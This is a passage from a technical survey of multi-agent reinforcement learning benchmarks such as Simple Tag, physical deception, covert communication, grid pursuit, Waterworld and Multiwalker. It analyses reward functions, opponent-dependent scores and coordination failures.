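| Keep-away (Simple Push) | One agent, one adversary | Equal | The agent knows the target | Agent's distance to the target |
| Covert communication (Simple Crypto) | Alice and Bob against Eve | Nobody moves | Alice knows the message, and Alice and Bob share a key | Whether Eve decodes the message |

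None of the four is strictly zero-sum, because one side's gain doesn't always equal the other's loss.

### Predator-prey

Simple Tag puts three predators, one prey and two large round obstacles in the usual square. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag* calls the predators "adversaries", while Lowe and colleagues use that word for the prey.

The prey has a top speed of 1.3 and the predators 1.0, according to the Farama Foundation's source code for *Simple Tag*. In open space, a single predator can't catch a prey that flees well, so the predators have to come from several sides. *QSIM* (2026), which tests a new form of Q-learning on the task, describes this as cornering and trapping the prey. All four agents see one another's positions. The predators also see the prey's velocity, but no agent sees a predator's.

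At every step, for each predator touching the prey, the prey loses 10 and each of the three predators gains 10. The predators therefore gain 30 in total for every 10 the prey loses, and a predator that stands still gains as much as the one that made the catch. By default, predators get no reward for moving closer to the prey, so they receive nothing until one of them touches it.

Only a penalty keeps the prey inside the square. For each coordinate, at a distance $x$ from the centre line, the prey loses

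$$b(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x<0.9\\ 10\,(x-0.9) & 0.9\le x<1\\ \min(e^{2x-2},\,10) & x\ge 1\end{cases}$$

At $x=1.5$ the penalty is about 2.7 per step, roughly a quarter of the penalty for one touch, so a prey being chased can get a higher reward by leaving the square. The predators receive no such penalty and can follow it.

The ratio of the predators' speed to the prey's largely determines how much teamwork the predators need. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, varied this ratio in a similar chase on a plane that wraps around. Pursuers trained on gradually harder ratios still made captures at half the evader's speed, while the competing methods failed below a ratio of 0.8. The slower the pursuers were, the more information they passed to each other through their positions, up to 0.375 bits per step. The ratio in Simple Tag is 0.77, but Grupen's thresholds don't carry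 over directly because the wrapped plane has no edges.

The current version of Simple Tag has an optional training mode that starts the prey at 50% of its normal speed, then raises it to 75% and 100%. At the first two settings, the prey's top speeds are 0.65 and 0.975, both below a predator's. A single predator can win at those stages by simple pursuit, so success there is not evidence of teamwork.

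The Farama Foundation's *Simple World Comm* describes a larger variant that adds food for the prey, forests that hide the agents inside them, and a lead predator that can see into the forests and signal to the other predators.

### Physical deception

In Simple Adversary, two teammates and an adversary share the square with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Only the teammates' observations identify the target. The adversary observes both landmarks and both teammates, but has to infer the target from the teammates' behavior. The discs pass through each other, so agents cannot block one another.

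Let $D$ be the adversary's distance to the target and $m$ the distance from the target to the nearer teammate. In the Farama Foundation's source code for *Simple Adversary*, the rewards at each step are

$$r_{\text{team}} = D - m,\qquad r_{\text{adversary}} = -D .$$

Suppose that the landmarks are one unit apart and everyone has had time to arrive.

| Where the teammates stand | What the adversary does | Team reward | Adversary reward |
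|---|---|---|---|
| One on the target, one far from both landmarks | Follows the first to the target | 0 | 0 |
| One on each landmark | Has to guess | 0.5 on average | −0.5 on average |
| Both on the wrong landmark | Follows them | 0 | −1 |
| Both on the wrong landmark | Has learned the trick and goes to the other | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, a single teammate on the target fully satisfies the $m$ part of the reward but shows the adversary where to go. When the teammates cover both landmarks, the adversary sees the same positions whichever landmark is the target. If it stands a distance $x$ along the line between them, its average distance to the target is $(x+(1-x))/2=0.5$, and any point off the line is worse. An adversary can also hold the team to 0.5 by ignoring the teammates and waiting halfway between the landmarks. Covering both landmarks is therefore the best the team can do against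 an opponent that makes no mistakes. Sending both teammates to the wrong landmark earns no more than the first plan even when it works, and the team loses a full point once the adversary catches on.

The teammates can still reveal the target by how they move. The team earns more the sooner one of them reaches the target, so the nearer teammate has an incentive to rush there while the other moves more slowly. The adversary observes positions but not velocities, so it needs memory to tell which way a teammate is heading.

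The Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary* also has an option that limits how many neighbours and landmarks each agent sees. It comes with a warning that this may make the task unsolvable, since teammates that can't see every landmark may be unable to cover them all.

### Keep-away and covert communication

Simple Push has a single agent that knows the target and an adversary that doesn't. The agent's reward is minus its distance $a$ to the target. The adversary, at a distance $b$ from the target, earns $a-b$, so it does best by occupying the target and pushing the agent away. Every step the agent takes towards the target also reveals the target's location, and the agent has no partner to act as a decoy. The Farama Foundation's *Simple Push* mentions only one landmark, which would leave the adversary nothing to infer, but the foundation's source code creates two and picks one at random as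 the target. Lowe and colleagues describe a more general form of keep-away, with any number of agents and adversaries.

In the Farama Foundation's *Simple Crypto*, Alice has to send Bob one of two messages over a channel that Eve can read. Alice and Bob share a random key with two possible values. They get +2 if only Bob decodes the message, −2 if only Eve does, and 0 otherwise. Eve gets 0 for decoding it and −2 for failing.

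If Alice sends the message as it is, Bob and Eve both read it and everyone gets 0. Alice and Bob do better if she sends one symbol when the message and key match and another when they differ. Bob has the key, so he can recover the message. Eve sees each symbol half the time whatever the message is, so she can only guess. Alice and Bob then average +1 and Eve −1. Which symbol means "match" is a convention, as in Speaker-Listener.

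### Scores that depend on the opponent

A high number of touches in Simple Tag can come from good predators or from a prey that flees badly. If both sides improve equally, the number may not change. To address this, Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with its single-agent counterpart, DDPG, by pairing teams trained with each method against opponents trained with each method.

| Team | Opponent | Touches per episode, prey 30% faster | Touches per episode, prey twice as fast | Deception: team / adversary success | Covert: Bob / Eve success |
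|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 | 94.4% / 39.2% | 96.5% / 52.1% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 | 92.2% / 16.4% | 96.8% / 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 | 68.9% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 64.3% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 | 74.7% / 38.6% | 92.7% / 67.6% |

For predator-prey, Lowe and colleagues highlight that MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times. That comparison changes both sides at once. Against DDPG prey, MADDPG predators made far more touches than DDPG predators (16.1 to 9.4), but against MADDPG prey they were only slightly ahead (11.0 to 10.3). When the prey was twice as fast, MADDPG predators made more touches than DDPG predators against DDPG prey but fewer against MADDPG prey. This reversal may be noise, since the figures come from three seeds with no measure of variation, but testing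 a single pairing would not have shown it at all.

In physical deception, Lowe and colleagues' full results show that MADDPG teams got close to the target in 94.4% of cases. The paper reports this as the rate at which teams deceived the adversary by covering all the landmarks, but one teammate can get close to the target alone. The adversary's success rate is better evidence of deception. A DDPG adversary reached the target in 16.4% of cases against a MADDPG team, compared with 38.6% against a DDPG team. Lowe and colleagues also saw DDPG teams make the mistake in the first row of the earlier example. One teammate went straight for the target with the adversary behind it, and the other scattered.

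The adversary's success rate is still hard to interpret. Against a team that covers both landmarks, an adversary that picks one at random succeeds about half the time, while one that waits halfway between well-separated landmarks never succeeds, but both earn the same average reward. So a rate of 16.4% may partly reflect an adversary that learned to wait in the middle. The 59.0% that a MADDPG adversary achieved against DDPG teams is easier to interpret because it is higher than the rate expected from guessing.

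Lowe and colleagues score covert communication by subtracting Eve's success rate from Bob's. Against a DDPG Eve, the difference was 52.4 percentage points when Alice and Bob were trained with MADDPG and 25.1 when they were trained with DDPG. If Bob were always right and Eve guessed at random, the difference would be 50 points. MADDPG exceeded that only because this Eve was right less than half the time. Against the stronger MADDPG Eve, the gap between the methods was wider, with scores of 44.4 for MADDPG and 1.0 for DDPG.

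Lowe and colleagues don't state whether the two sides of a mixed pair trained together or met only for the test, but the covert communication results suggest that they trained together. Neither Alice nor Bob observes anything Eve does, so if they had finished training before the test, Bob would decode equally well against any Eve. DDPG Bobs instead decoded 92.7% of messages with a DDPG Eve and 65.3% with a MADDPG Eve. Unless the runs happened to differ by that much, Alice and Bob learned alongside the Eve they were tested with, and a better Eve disrupted their learning. The scores would then measure how well a method learns against another learner, not how well a finished policy performs against an unfamiliar opponent.

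### Policy ensembles

Lowe and colleagues were concerned that an agent in a competitive task can become strong by overfitting to its opponent's habits and then fail when the opponent changes. To address this, they trained an ensemble of sub-policies for each agent. The program picks one sub-policy at random at the start of each episode, and each sub-policy learns only from the episodes it played. Opponents must therefore handle several styles of play. The experiments used three sub-policies in keep-away and two in predator-prey, and teammates always switched sub-policies together.

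| Measure | Both single | Only the adversary has an ensemble | Only the team has an ensemble | Both have ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away: frames in which the adversary holds the target | 7.94 | 8.35 | 7.74 | 8.11 |
| Physical deception: frames the adversary spends at the target | 4.25 | 5.55 | 4.10 | 4.44 |
| Predator-prey: touches on the prey, here the adversary | 0.201 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 0.17 |

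Switching one side to an ensemble helped that side in every comparison. The gain was 5% or less in keep-away but varied widely in the other two tasks. Against single-policy teams, using an ensemble for the prey cut touches on it by 38%, and using one for the deceived adversary gave it 31% more time at the target. When the team used the ensemble against a single-policy adversary, it gained only 4 to 5% in those tasks. The consistent direction is encouraging, but Lowe and colleagues again give no measure of variation. They also tested ensembles only against MADDPG opponents, so it is unclear how ensembles would perform against a different kind of learner.

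### Freezing the opponent

Testing every method against every method, including itself, quickly requires many pairings. Two methods need four, and nine need 81. Papoudakis and colleagues avoided this in their nine-method comparison by turning Simple Tag and Simple Adversary into cooperative tasks. They trained all the agents together with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, then froze the prey and the adversary, which kept acting but no longer learned, and trained new teams against them.

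Every method now faced the same opponent, so the returns could be compared directly. The teams also shared a single reward, which made it possible to include VDN and QMIX. On the frozen version of Simple Tag, QMIX had the highest return, 31.18, compared with 24.50 for VDN, 19.44 for IPPO and 12.50 for MADDPG. On the frozen version of Simple Adversary, IPPO had the highest return, 12.17, while QMIX had 9.67.

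However, these opponents were not strong. They had trained for about 625,000 steps with a method that did poorly in the same comparison. The new teams practised against them for 2 million or 20 million steps, depending on the method. Littman's soccer experiment had already shown that a challenger can learn to beat a fixed player with enough practice. A high return on a frozen task may mean that a method is good at finding the weaknesses of one particular network.

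Physical deception loses the most when the adversary is frozen. A learning adversary would soon exploit a team that always revealed the target in the same way, but a frozen one never adapts. For instance, if the frozen adversary tends to follow whichever teammate moves first, the team can send a decoy to the wrong landmark every time. In the earlier example, this would earn the team up to 1 per step, twice what it could expect against an adversary that plays well. The team can therefore succeed without learning to hide the target. Freezing also removes the non-stationarity that came from the opponent, though the teammates still change as they learn. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that competitive environments need separate study.

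Results are easier to compare only if the papers also use the same frozen network. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) follows the same procedure in Simple Tag, but with two predators instead of three and a prey trained by the paper's own algorithm. Its returns can't be compared with the 31.18 for QMIX, even though both tasks are called Simple Tag.

Other recent variants change what counts as a success or use more than one fixed opponent. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), episodes last 100 steps, and the pursuers earn a reward only when at least two of them touch the evader at once. In the default Simple Tag, one predator can make the catch alone. *SLICR* (2026) uses separate sets of predator strategies for training and evaluation. One set consists of simple rules, such as chasing the prey or following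 a randomly chosen predator. Another includes predators that head for the prey's projected position or approach from different directions. Testing against strategies absent from training restores some of the uncertainty that a single frozen opponent removes, although none of these opponents adapts during play.

### Recent work with learning opponents

Some researchers still let both sides learn. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) uses physical deception to test whether agents can work out rewards they have not been given. Both sides start by acting at random, and over 50 rounds of updates the two teammates estimate their own goal and the adversary's from the behaviour they observe. The team's return converged to that of ordinary MARL agents with the paper's method, BISIRL, and with an older one, MA-IRL, but not with CIRL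 or ML-IRL.

In this task, a team can get the same return through very different behaviour, so matching its return is only limited evidence of matching its behaviour. In the worked example, the team gets 0 both when it leads the adversary to the target and when it lures the adversary to the wrong landmark. The adversary gets 0 in the first case and −1 in the second, so telling the cases apart requires both sides' returns.

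*Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) follows a 2017 suggestion by Lowe and colleagues to limit each critic to nearby agents. It compares the resulting method, MADDPG-K, with MADDPG on several particle tasks, including Simple Tag and Simple Adversary. It also adds agents to some of the tasks to test how well MADDPG-K performs as each critic takes input from a smaller share of the group.

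*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) uses a separate particle world with many prey. Each agent has a heading and observes at most the six nearest predators and six nearest prey. After competitive training, the prey aligned their headings whether or not predators were present, but they moved closer together only when there were predators, which suggests that the threat caused the bunching. In a confined space, the prey also swirled, both with and without predators, so the walls are a more likely cause of the swirling. The default Simple Tag could not produce these group behaviours because it has only one prey.

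## Pursuit on a grid

Research on pursuit predates MARL. Rufus Isaacs treated pursuit as a differential game, in which equations describe how a pursuer and an evader move. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward multi-target self-organizing pursuit in a partially observable Markov game* that most work in this line concerns two players with opposed interests. In such games the pursuer has no teammates. *On Optimal Cooperation of Knowledge Sources*, a Boeing technical report by Benda, Jagannathan and Dodhiawala (1986), turned pursuit into a team problem. Four predators had to surround one randomly moving prey on a grid, and the aim was to find out how the predators should communicate.

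### Tan's hunters

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993), the hunters learn to chase randomly moving prey on a small bounded grid, where several agents can share a cell. A hunter observes the relative position of the nearest prey, or a default value if it sees none, and learns a table of Q-values for its four moves. A capture earns a reward, and every other move incurs a small penalty. Tan used independent hunters as the baseline and tested what hunters gain by sharing what they see, what they have experienced or what they have learned.

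Sharing observations helped the hunters only if they could see far enough. Tan first paired a single hunter with a scout that moved at random and reported the prey it saw but could not capture any. The hunter captured prey sooner, and the benefit grew with the scout's visual range. Tan then had two hunters scout for each other. They did better than independent hunters both during and after training when they had the longest visual range. Hunters with the shortest range did worse during training and no better afterwards, because they could not stay with the prey long enough for their partners to learn to catch up.

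Sharing experience sped up learning but did not change the final performance. Tan's hunters used one common policy, averaged their policies every 10, 50 or 200 steps, replayed each other's successful hunts, or replayed the hunts of an expert that always took the shortest path. With each of these four methods, hunters did better than independent hunters early in training. Replaying the expert's hunts helped most, and Tan found that none of the other three methods was clearly best. The common policy, an early form of parameter sharing, gets twice as much experience per step when two hunters update it.

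In these experiments, a lone hunter could capture the prey. For a joint task, Tan required two hunters, each in the prey's cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey, but often for different ones, and their performance never stabilized. Hunters that also observed their partner's position learned more slowly at first, then overtook the independent hunters. Hunters that shared their sightings as well started slowest but eventually performed best. The larger table would be expected to slow early learning. A hunter that sees two cells in every direction has 26 possible observations, counting "nothing in sight", and adding its partner's position raises this to as many as 676.

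The ranking was the same with only one prey, even though heading straight for it might seem good enough. Tan concluded that the hunters had learned to herd the prey, but based this on their shorter capture times rather than an analysis of how they moved.

Tan's independent hunters did worse on the joint task, but they also could not see each other. The hunters that watched their partners still learned individually, so they would now be called independent learners with better observations. The experiment therefore shows the value of information about a partner, not of central training. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of information and central training in a predator-prey grid where every agent sees everything and the learners use exact tables. Across several limits on the agents' speed and stamina,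 centralised Q-learning had no consistent advantage, and independent learners frequently beat it.

### The neural-network version

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) scaled pursuit up for neural networks and presented it alongside two physical tasks, Waterworld and Multiwalker. Its main comparison uses a 16×16 grid with obstacles, 8 pursuers and 30 evaders that move at random. Each pursuer sees a 7×7 window around itself and at every step moves to a neighbouring cell or stays. Surrounding an evader on four sides earns a reward of 5, and encountering one earns 0.01. The smaller reward gives the pursuers something to learn from before their first capture.

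At the start, an observation window that lies fully inside the grid contains between five and six evaders on average, so the pursuers hardly need to search. Reaching an evader from different sides is harder, but it is easier near a wall. According to Terry and colleagues, the edges of the grid count towards a capture, so three pursuers are enough at an edge and two in a corner. An evader that moves randomly does not avoid either.

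Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of training the pursuers:

- In centralised training, one network receives all eight observations and chooses all eight actions. With five actions each, the pursuers have 390,625 joint actions. The network avoids listing them by producing separate probabilities for each pursuer, 40 numbers in all, but it still has to cope with every combination of eight observations.
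- In concurrent training, each pursuer has its own network and acts on its own observation, while all of them learn from the team's reward. This makes it easier for pursuers to take on different roles. However, each learns only from its own experience, and the other seven keep changing.
- In parameter sharing, all eight pursuers use one network, but each acts on its own observation.

Parameter sharing and concurrent training both earned higher returns than centralised training, and the differences were statistically significant. Parameter sharing also beat centralised training with convolutional networks, which are suited to images, and with networks that had a memory.

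A centralised controller has all the information the separate pursuers have, so the best possible one can do at least as well as they do. The trained controller's low score shows that it was harder to train, not that the extra information was useless. The result also does not count against a centralised critic, which is used only during training.

Gupta and colleagues used a hand-written baseline in which each pursuer moves towards the nearest evader in view, or at random if there is none. They plotted its returns beside those of the learned policies but discussed only how the training schemes ranked. The baseline is a weak test of teamwork because its pursuers ignore one another, so several may chase the same evader from the same side. A script that assigned each pursuer a different side of the evader would be a more demanding comparison.

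Gupta and colleagues also observed that when more than four learned pursuers met, they split into teams of four. The pursuers seemed to herd the evaders together. Such behaviour can look elaborate and still come from a relatively simple decision process, as *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* reports for simulated predators.

Rewarding only the pursuers involved in a capture, instead of all eight, consistently improved learning, as one would expect if credit assignment was holding them back. Deep Q-learning (DQN) did worse than the policy-gradient method, TRPO. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the cause was non-stationarity, which makes DQN's stored experience out of date. This can't be the whole explanation, because Terry and colleagues later described Ape-X DQN, which also reuses stored experience, as the best-performing method on the task.

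### One name, several games

Gupta and colleagues used three capture rules. Besides the main version, they ran a 5×5 grid on which two pursuers had to enter the evader's cell together. Parameter sharing with TRPO averaged a return of 9.36 on this grid, against 9.29 for a traditional planning method, a difference well within the error. They also ran a 128×128 grid with 200 pursuers, at least 16 of which had to occupy the same cell as an evader to capture it. An ordinary reactive network did poorly on this larger grid, but a convolutional one learned to make captures.

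PettingZoo's two-line change to pursuit altered when the program checks for captures. In the original code, the pursuers moved first, then the evaders, and the program checked for captures last, so an evader could escape a complete encirclement by luck. Terry and colleagues moved the check to before the evaders' move. After this change, learned policies collected 22% more reward on average with Ape-X DQN and 16% more with PPO.

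The current edition of the Farama Foundation's *Pursuit* also penalizes each pursuer 0.1 per step and by default shares rewards among all the pursuers. If a team takes 300 steps to catch all 30 evaders, with four pursuers at each capture, the captures add 600 to the reward summed over the pursuers, and the step penalty subtracts 240. Under the 2017 rewards, the same play would lose nothing. The version number matters too, because the version history lists a change to how rewards are shared and fixes to the observations and to a "collection bug".

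Users make their own changes on top of these. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) kept the grid and the number of agents but let two pursuers make a capture and raised both rewards. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a separate platform with nine variants of pursuit, some of which penalise collisions. The table gives the rewards for its variants and the rule for capture by surrounding.

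| Version | What counts as a capture | Touching or being next to an evader | Capture | Each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, main grid | Surrounding on four sides | 0.01 | 5 | No charge |
| Farama Foundation, current default | Surrounding completely | 0.01 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Subramanian and colleagues | At least two pursuers around the evader | 1 | 30 | −0.1 |
| MatrixWorld, surrounding variants | Pursuers, walls or obstacles block every move | 0.1 | 10 | −0.05 |

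The ratio of the capture reward to the touch reward affects what the agents learn as well as the scale of their scores. A capture is worth 500 touches in the Farama Foundation's version and 30 in that of Subramanian and colleagues, so staying near an evader without catching it is far more attractive in the second. Subramanian and colleagues also report the number of evaders caught, which is easier to interpret than the return, but a capture that requires two pursuers is still easier than one that requires four.

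The games also differ in what happens to a captured evader. PettingZoo removes it, which makes the remaining evaders harder to find. In Sun and colleagues' 2022 pursuit game, the captured target stays on the grid.

MatrixWorld penalizes collisions, which reveals a difficulty that the standard scores don't show. Pursuers have to converge on a few cells to surround an evader, so they get in each other's way. In a test with 20 pursuers and 5 evaders, the penalty for a collision was 12, which was larger than the reward for a capture. The pursuers still collided after more than 1,000 rounds of training, and the conflicts became more frequent as they got better at making captures.

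### When a lone attempt costs the team

In standard Pursuit, a pursuer that reaches an evader too early only loses time. Penalised variants reduce the team's reward when an agent attempts a capture alone. Son and colleagues used one in 2019 to test QTRAN, a value-decomposition method, and Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson used another in 2020 to test deep coordination graphs. In the 2020 version, eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10×10 grid, and each agent can move in four directions, stay or try to catch. Two agents next to the same prey must choose "catch" together to earn a reward of 10. If only one does, the team loses $p$.

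For two agents already next to a prey, the immediate rewards are

$$\begin{pmatrix}10 & -p\\ -p & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where the first row and column stand for "catch" and the others for any of the remaining five actions. Early in training, both agents choose among their six actions at random. An agent that tries to catch then earns $(10-5p)/6$ on average, and one that does anything else earns $-p/6$. With a penalty of 2, catching looks better (0 against −0.33). With a penalty of 3, it looks worse (−0.83 against −0.5), although a joint catch would still earn 10.

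VDN fails in the same way despite its central training. When the agents explore independently, its best-fitting sum of per-agent values ranks each action by its average reward over the partner's choices. In this example, the agents learn to avoid catching if the penalty exceeds 2.5, or 1 if the partner is next to the prey only half the time. Joint catches then become rarer, which lowers the estimated value of "catch" further.

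QMIX cannot represent these rewards exactly either, because, as in the penalty game, whether an agent should catch depends on what its partner does at the same moment.

The climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, shows how agents can remain stuck even after they stop acting at random. In the layout that Papoudakis and colleagues used, one agent picks a row, the other a column, and both receive the entry:

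$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 6 & 5\\ -30 & 7 & 0\\ 11 & -30 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Against a partner who picks columns at random, the three rows earn 3.67, −7.67 and −6.33 on average, so the first row looks best. The column player's averages are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, so it prefers the third column, and this combination earns 5.

Now suppose the agents take turns choosing the best reply to each other. The column player moves to the second column, which raises the reward to 6. The row player then moves to the second row, which raises it to 7. Neither agent can then raise the reward alone. If only the row player moves to the third row, or only the column player moves to the first column, both get −30. They can reach 11 only by moving at the same time.

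Agents rarely reach the 11 through random exploration. If each agent usually plays its part of the 7 and picks at random one time in ten, they reach the 11 about once in 900 plays. Against a partner behaving this way, the third row earns the row player about −27.6 on average. It would beat the second row only if the partner chose the first column at least 47% of the time and the second column otherwise. More exploration does not easily fix this, because a partner acting at random is what made the third row look bad. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation, which means that an agent judges an action by its results with the partner's usual behaviour rather than with the partner's best response. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, most of the nine methods averaged about 7 per play.

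Gupta and colleagues' learned policy matched a planning method on the 5×5 grid, but this doesn't prove that the policy was the best possible. The planning method improves one pursuer's policy at a time while the other's stays fixed, until neither changes. Like the climb that stopped at 7, it can stop before reaching the best pair of policies.

Both new methods relax the restriction that causes VDN's error. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value during training and adjusts the agents' separate values so that they give the same best joint action. Its advantage over VDN and QMIX was larger with heavier penalties. A deep coordination graph adds a value for each connected pair of agents, so "both catch" can score highly even when each lone catch scores badly. It still worked at penalties where VDN failed. To find the best joint action, however, the agents have to exchange messages while they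 act, so execution is no longer fully decentralised.

In the Farama Foundation's *Adversarial Pursuit*, pursuers lose 0.2 reward by default whenever they tag anything. They are larger and much slower than their prey, so they have to trap it together before they can tag it repeatedly. But the penalty doesn't test whether a pursuer can predict what its partner will do, because it applies whether or not a teammate is helping. A pursuer can learn to avoid careless tagging without that prediction.

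### Evaders that learn

A random evader tests whether pursuers can gather around a target that moves unpredictably but doesn't try to escape. It will move into a corner or towards the pursuers as readily as away from them. Tan already recognized that if this prey were replaced with one that knew how to escape, hunters might take a long time to succeed often enough to learn.

In *MatrixWorld*, Sun and colleagues alternated between training 8 pursuers and training 30 evaders on a 40×40 grid. When each side practised only against the other's latest version, skills appeared, vanished and came back in cycles. For example, evaders could learn to escape one generation of pursuers and lose that ability a few generations later. The cycles disappeared when both sides also practised against all past versions of their opponents.

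Evaders trained against learning pursuers did better against a wide range of opponents than evaders trained against random or already skilled pursuers. But pursuers trained against learning evaders were not significantly better than pursuers trained against random ones. The pursuers' result is somewhat reassuring for users of the standard task, but in this experiment a lone pursuer could capture an evader by entering its cell. The result may not hold when four pursuers have to surround a clever evader that can escape through a gap between them.

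In *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, Xu and Dang (2025) also had both sides learn in a bounded grid world. They defined six basic pursuit actions, including flanking and engaging. Naming the actions lets researchers describe how the pursuers respond to an adapting evader, which they could not learn from the capture rate alone.

Work on real robots has so far used simpler evaders. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de Souza, Newbury and colleagues (2021) transferred a learned policy to three pursuer drones as a proof of concept. In their simulations, the evader could travel at up to twice the pursuers' speed and turn freely, while the pursuers could turn only gradually. The evader either followed a fixed path or used a fixed formula to move away from nearby pursuers and walls, so it was harder to catch than a random walker but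 never adapted to the pursuers' tactics. The capture rule did not require teamwork, since one pursuer within a set distance was enough, but the evader's speed made teamwork useful.

De Souza and colleagues also found that how they made early training easier affected which tactics the pursuers learned. Starting with a large capture distance and shrinking it discouraged simple chasing and encouraged more sophisticated behaviour. When they changed the pursuers' speed instead, the pursuers mostly learned to follow the evader directly and then had trouble learning anything better.

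## Shared physical tasks in Waterworld and Multiwalker

Gupta and colleagues published Pursuit alongside two tasks in which agents apply continuous forces instead of stepping between cells. Swimmers gather food in Waterworld, and two-legged robots carry a package in Multiwalker. The Farama Foundation's *SISL* explains that the three tasks form the SISL suite, named after the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. Neither physical task has a message channel, so agents cooperate mainly through what they touch.

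### Waterworld

The current default version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Waterworld*, puts five swimmers in a walled square with sides of length 1. The square also contains five moving pieces of food, ten moving pieces of poison and a round obstacle in the middle. Two swimmers must touch the same piece of food at once to capture it. At each step, a swimmer chooses a horizontal and a vertical thrust, with a combined size of up to 0.01, and the program adds them to the swimmer's velocity.

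Each swimmer has 30 evenly spaced sensors with a range of 0.2. Each sensor measures the distance to the obstacle, the wall, food, poison and other swimmers, and the speed of the food, poison and other swimmers. Two more numbers show whether the swimmer is touching food or poison, so an observation has 242 numbers in total. The default settings in the code specify 20 sensors, which would give 162 numbers, so a paper that uses "the default" should state the number of sensors.

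Swimmer $i$'s own reward at each step is

$$r_i = 10\,c_i + 0.01\,e_i - p_i - 0.5\,\lVert a_i\rVert ,$$

where $c_i$ counts the food it helps to capture, $e_i$ the food it touches, $p_i$ the poison it touches, and $a_i$ is its thrust. The 0.01 is a shaping reward, added to help learning, like the one for encountering an evader in Pursuit. It is small enough not to replace the real goal, since a swimmer that touched one piece of food for all 500 steps of an episode would earn 5, half the reward for one capture. The last term puts a price on effort. Full thrust throughout the episode costs 2.5.

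Gupta and colleagues used a much harder version with 16 swimmers, in which at least eight had to cooperate to catch each piece of food.

### Multiwalker

In Multiwalker, the package lies across the tops of all the walkers and is too large for one walker to move alone. The Farama Foundation's *Multiwalker* has three walkers by default. Each controls the hip and knee of both legs, so an action is four numbers between −1 and 1.

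Each walker observes 31 numbers. Fourteen describe its own body, ten are laser readings of the ground nearby, four give the relative positions of its neighbours, and three give its position relative to the package and the package's angle. The neighbour and package readings contain a little random noise. If one walker lags or stoops, the package shifts or tilts, and the others can detect this from their package readings as well as from the change in load.

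Before any averaging over the team, walker $i$ receives

$$r_i = \Delta x - 5\,\Delta\theta_i - 100\,F - 10\,f_i .$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the package's forward movement and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the tilt of walker $i$'s head away from level. $F$ is 1 if the attempt fails because the package falls or goes off the left edge, or because any walker falls. $f_i$ is 1 if walker $i$ itself falls. The episode ends without a penalty if the package goes off the right edge or the episode reaches its limit of 500 steps.

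The head-angle term is the shaping reward. A walker that tips by 0.1 radians loses 0.5 and gets it back when it straightens up. The term therefore penalizes tipping before the walker falls, but the gains and losses mostly cancel over an episode, so it has little effect on which way of walking scores best.

The penalty for a failure is much larger than the reward for a step forward. For a related version with two separate objectives, the Farama Foundation's *momultiwalker stability* lists 0.46 as the maximum reward for one step's progress. At that rate, a walker would need 218 steps to make up for a single failure.

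### Local and shared reward

Both tasks let the experimenter choose between rewarding each agent for its own results and giving every agent the team's average reward. Suppose two walkers, A and B, are carrying the package, which moves forward by 0.3 in one step. A stumbles and its head tips by 0.1 radians, while B stays level. The table compares this step with a steady one and with a fall. The figures for the fall omit the small movement and tilt terms.

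| What happens | Local reward for A | Local reward for B | Shared reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both walk steadily | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A stumbles, B does not | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| A falls, B does not | −110 | −100 | −105 |

Training compares each reward with the expected reward. If the expected reward is 0.3 for both walkers, then under local reward A's stumble puts its reward 0.5 below expectation, while B's reward matches expectation. Under shared reward, both are 0.25 below. Training then discourages B's good step, and A's penalty for stumbling is half what it was under local reward. With ten walkers, it would be a tenth.

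Local reward can also misplace blame, because B may have caused A's stumble by walking too fast. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that in Multiwalker, an agent that only tries to move forward, ignoring the others, may make them fall. Local reward then penalizes A for B's mistake but not B, whereas shared reward at least gives B a reason to avoid it. So local reward assigns credit better when agents cause their own failures, and shared reward does better when they cause one another's.

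The last row shows that even "local" reward in Multiwalker is mostly shared. The package's progress and the 100-point penalty are the same for every walker, and only the tilt term and the 10-point penalty differ. The choice between local and shared reward matters more if the experimenter lets the episode continue after a fall, because a fallen walker then loses 10 points on its own instead of ending the episode for the whole team.

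In Waterworld, the difference is much larger. When two of five swimmers capture food, local reward gives them 10 each and the others nothing. Shared reward gives all five 4, including any that were nowhere near. A setting called the local ratio, $\lambda$, blends the two:

$$r_i' = \lambda\, r_i + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_j .$$

The team's total reward is the same for every value of $\lambda$, so it can serve as a common score. By default, Waterworld uses fully local rewards and Multiwalker uses fully shared ones.

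### The 2017 experiments

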